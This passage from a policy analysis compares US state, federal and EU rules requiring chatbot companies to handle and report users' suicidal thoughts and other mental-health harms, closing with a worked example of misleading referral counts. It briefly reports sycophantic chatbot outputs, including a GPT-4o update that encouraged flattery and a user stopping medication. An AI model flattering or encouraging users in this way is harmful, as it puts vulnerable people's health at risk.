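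A company that the law covers must have a protocol for preventing its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline. It applies to adults as well as minors. The company must publish details of the protocol on its website, so outsiders can check whether the chatbot follows it. But the law doesn't specify how much detail is enough, and a protocol can't show how often the chatbot fails to recognise a crisis.

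The reporting duty starts later. "Beginning July 1, 2027", a company must report three things each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention:

1. the annual "number of times the operator has issued a crisis service provider referral notification"
2. its protocols to "detect, remove, and respond to instances of suicidal ideation by users"
3. its protocols to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions with the user"

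The office must post data from the reports on its website. Each count covers the previous calendar year, so the first should cover 2026.

Only the first item is a number, and it counts notices, not people. One person who sees the hotline message on ten evenings could be counted ten times, and someone whose hints the software misses isn't counted. The report also leaves out how many people use the chatbot, how it responded apart from the notice, and what happened to the user. It doesn't cover psychosis, mania, emotional dependence or sycophancy. The law limits the report to the listed information, so a company can't add these topics, though it could publish information about them elsewhere.

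According to an analysis by the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill would have required companies to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. The second figure would have been especially valuable because it measures a failure of the product. The earlier version also required regular independent audits. The final law still requires companies to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", which is odd because they no longer have to report any such measurements.

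CalMatters (2025) reported that after the bill was amended, a technology trade group came to support it, while child safety advocates who had backed it turned against it.

The law may also be hard to enforce. A person injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but it is difficult to see how a missing annual report would injure a particular user.

In September 2026, California brought back part of what SB 243 had lost, but only for children. Chatbot developers must carry out and publish a child safety risk assessment every year and submit to independent audits, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) adds that developers must show how they tried to eliminate the risks. The assessments could become the most informative disclosures any state requires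 if they contain measurements and not just descriptions of policies. The audits check whether a company complies with the law and don't measure whether children are better off.

### New York and the other states

New York's first law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Mitrani, in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) requires a companion to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. The companion must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours as it continues. Violations can cost a company up to $15,000 a day. The law does not require companies to publish anything or report to an agency.

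Its definition is also narrower than California's. To count as a companion, a system must remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. A system is exempt if its maker designed and marketed it primarily for efficiency, research or technical help. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot could therefore argue that the law doesn't apply, even if many people confide in the product.

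California requires companies to remind known minors to take a break every three hours. According to OpenAI's figures, very few teenagers use ChatGPT for that long without stopping, so most would never see a reminder.

A second New York law, signed on 28 October 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It prohibits twelve kinds of "unsafe" companion feature for users under 18, including flattery, encouraging secrecy and claiming to have emotions. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies will also have to check users' ages. The law bans some sycophancy towards minors, but it will produce evidence only if someone looks for violations. The state will set up a website for complaints about chatbot companies, which may expose some problems, but teenagers who enjoy being flattered are unlikely to use it.

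Many of the other states that passed chatbot laws in 2026 followed California. JCOTS lists Connecticut, Colorado, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Oregon and Washington among the states that modelled proposals on SB 243. Most state proposals include crisis protocols and reporting requirements, such as annual reports on safety figures and adverse incidents. The public could learn more from incident reports than from California's count of notices, especially if the reports must cover bad answers as well as users in crisis.

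Reports from different states will be hard to combine unless the states agree on definitions. States also generally lack an agency with the technical expertise to say what vague terms mean, and attorneys general have many other consumer problems to deal with. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported that technology companies were trying to influence the wording of these laws and seeking rules that would exempt some of their key products.

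JCOTS recommended that Virginia go further than California. Its options include having companies report chatbots' inappropriate responses to people in crisis, file an assessment of emotional risks, and submit an annual report on users' complaints. Companies would send all of these to state health agencies, so the public would benefit only if the agencies published them.

### The attorneys general's letter

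In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". An earlier letter, in August, had focused on children. The December letter asked companies to test models for these problems before release and to let independent experts evaluate them and publish the results without the company's approval. It also asked companies to tell users directly if they had been exposed to such harmful outputs.

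That last request would have made a difference in April 2025, when OpenAI explained the sycophantic update to GPT-4o on its blog. Someone whom ChatGPT had just encouraged to stop taking a medicine might never have read the post, and a direct message would have been much more likely to reach them.

A company could decline the letter's requests without breaking a law. The letter still puts some pressure on companies, because attorneys general can sue under existing consumer protection laws. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it had harmed children and deceived adults. Like private lawsuits, such cases start only after someone suspects harm.

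### Congress

Congress had apparently passed no law specifically on chatbots by early December 2026. The House of Representatives passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act in June. According to JCOTS's summary, the bill's chatbot provisions would require disclosures that the chatbot is not human, crisis resources for minors, and break reminders after three hours. These measures would inform users but would not require companies to report publicly how many users are in trouble.

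A Senate committee advanced competing proposals, some of them on chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The House and Senate were still divided in October. Their biggest disagreement, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026), was whether social media platforms should have a legal duty to prevent certain harms to minors.

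Another bill, the SAFE BOTs Act, would instead have the federal health department study chatbots' effects on minors' mental health for four years. The study could produce better evidence than any company's annual report. But the bill would also stop states from legislating on the same matters, so some of the state rules might no longer apply.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful ones, to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. Serious incidents include deaths and serious harm to a person's health that an AI system led to, even indirectly.

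A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code describes manipulation mainly as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. This description, like Google's tests of manipulation, largely leaves out sycophancy and emotional dependence.

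The code mentions public mental health as an example when it tells companies to look for systemic risks beyond the four it names. A company that decides the risk isn't systemic doesn't have to give it the full assessment. A stricter regulator could argue that emotional dependence among millions of users is systemic by any ordinary meaning of the word.

Signatories send their full safety reports to the AI Office. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the public may see much less than the regulator. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but the Act still applies to its models.

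The Act also bans some manipulative systems that cause significant harm, and companies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious. Neither rule requires companies to report figures on users' mental health. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess serious negative effects on users' mental well-being and publish reports on them. This requirement would apply to a chatbot only if the European Commission designated the service as one of these platforms or search engines.

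### An example: a million users in distress

Suppose a company's general-purpose chatbot has a million users in distress each week. Of these, 600,000 express suicidal thoughts, and 400,000 show signs of delusions or emotional dependence without mentioning suicide. The company operates in the US and the EU, and its model counts as posing systemic risk.

| Regime | What the company must report | To whom |
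|---|---|---|
| FTC orders | Its research, complaints and internal figures, if it received an order | The FTC, mostly in confidence |
| SB 243 | Its crisis protocol now; the number of referral notices and its protocols from July 2027 | The public; the Office of Suicide Prevention, which posts the data |
| California's September 2026 law | An annual assessment of risks to children | The public, with independent audits |
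| New York's first companion law | That the chatbot is not human, plus a crisis referral where needed | The user |
| Other state laws | In some states, annual safety figures or incidents | State authorities |
| Attorneys general's letter | Nothing that is legally binding | Nobody |
| Federal chatbot law | Nothing, because none has passed | Nobody |
| EU AI Act and code | Its assessment of systemic risks, plus serious incidents | The AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |

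The company could comply with all of this without publishing the figure of one million. New York's and California's companion-chatbot laws would apply only if the chatbot met their definitions.

California's count could also be misleading. Suppose 2% of users live in California, the company counts only them, and its software detects 80% of those with suicidal thoughts. If each person it detects gets one notice a week, the company will report about 500,000 notices a year. If the software detects only 40%, the company will report about 250,000 and appear to have half as many users with suicidal thoughts. If the software detects 80% but shows each person three notices a week, the company will report about 1.5 million. The 8,000 Californians a week with delusions or signs of dependence won't affect any of these totals.

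In the EU, a company that has reason to think its chatbot contributed to a user's death must report it to the AI Office as a serious incident, and the code sets a ten-day deadline for the first report. But conversations usually stop when a user dies, so the company may learn of the death only if a relative, journalist or lawyer contacts it. Distress among users does not automatically count as a serious incident, even if it affects a million people.
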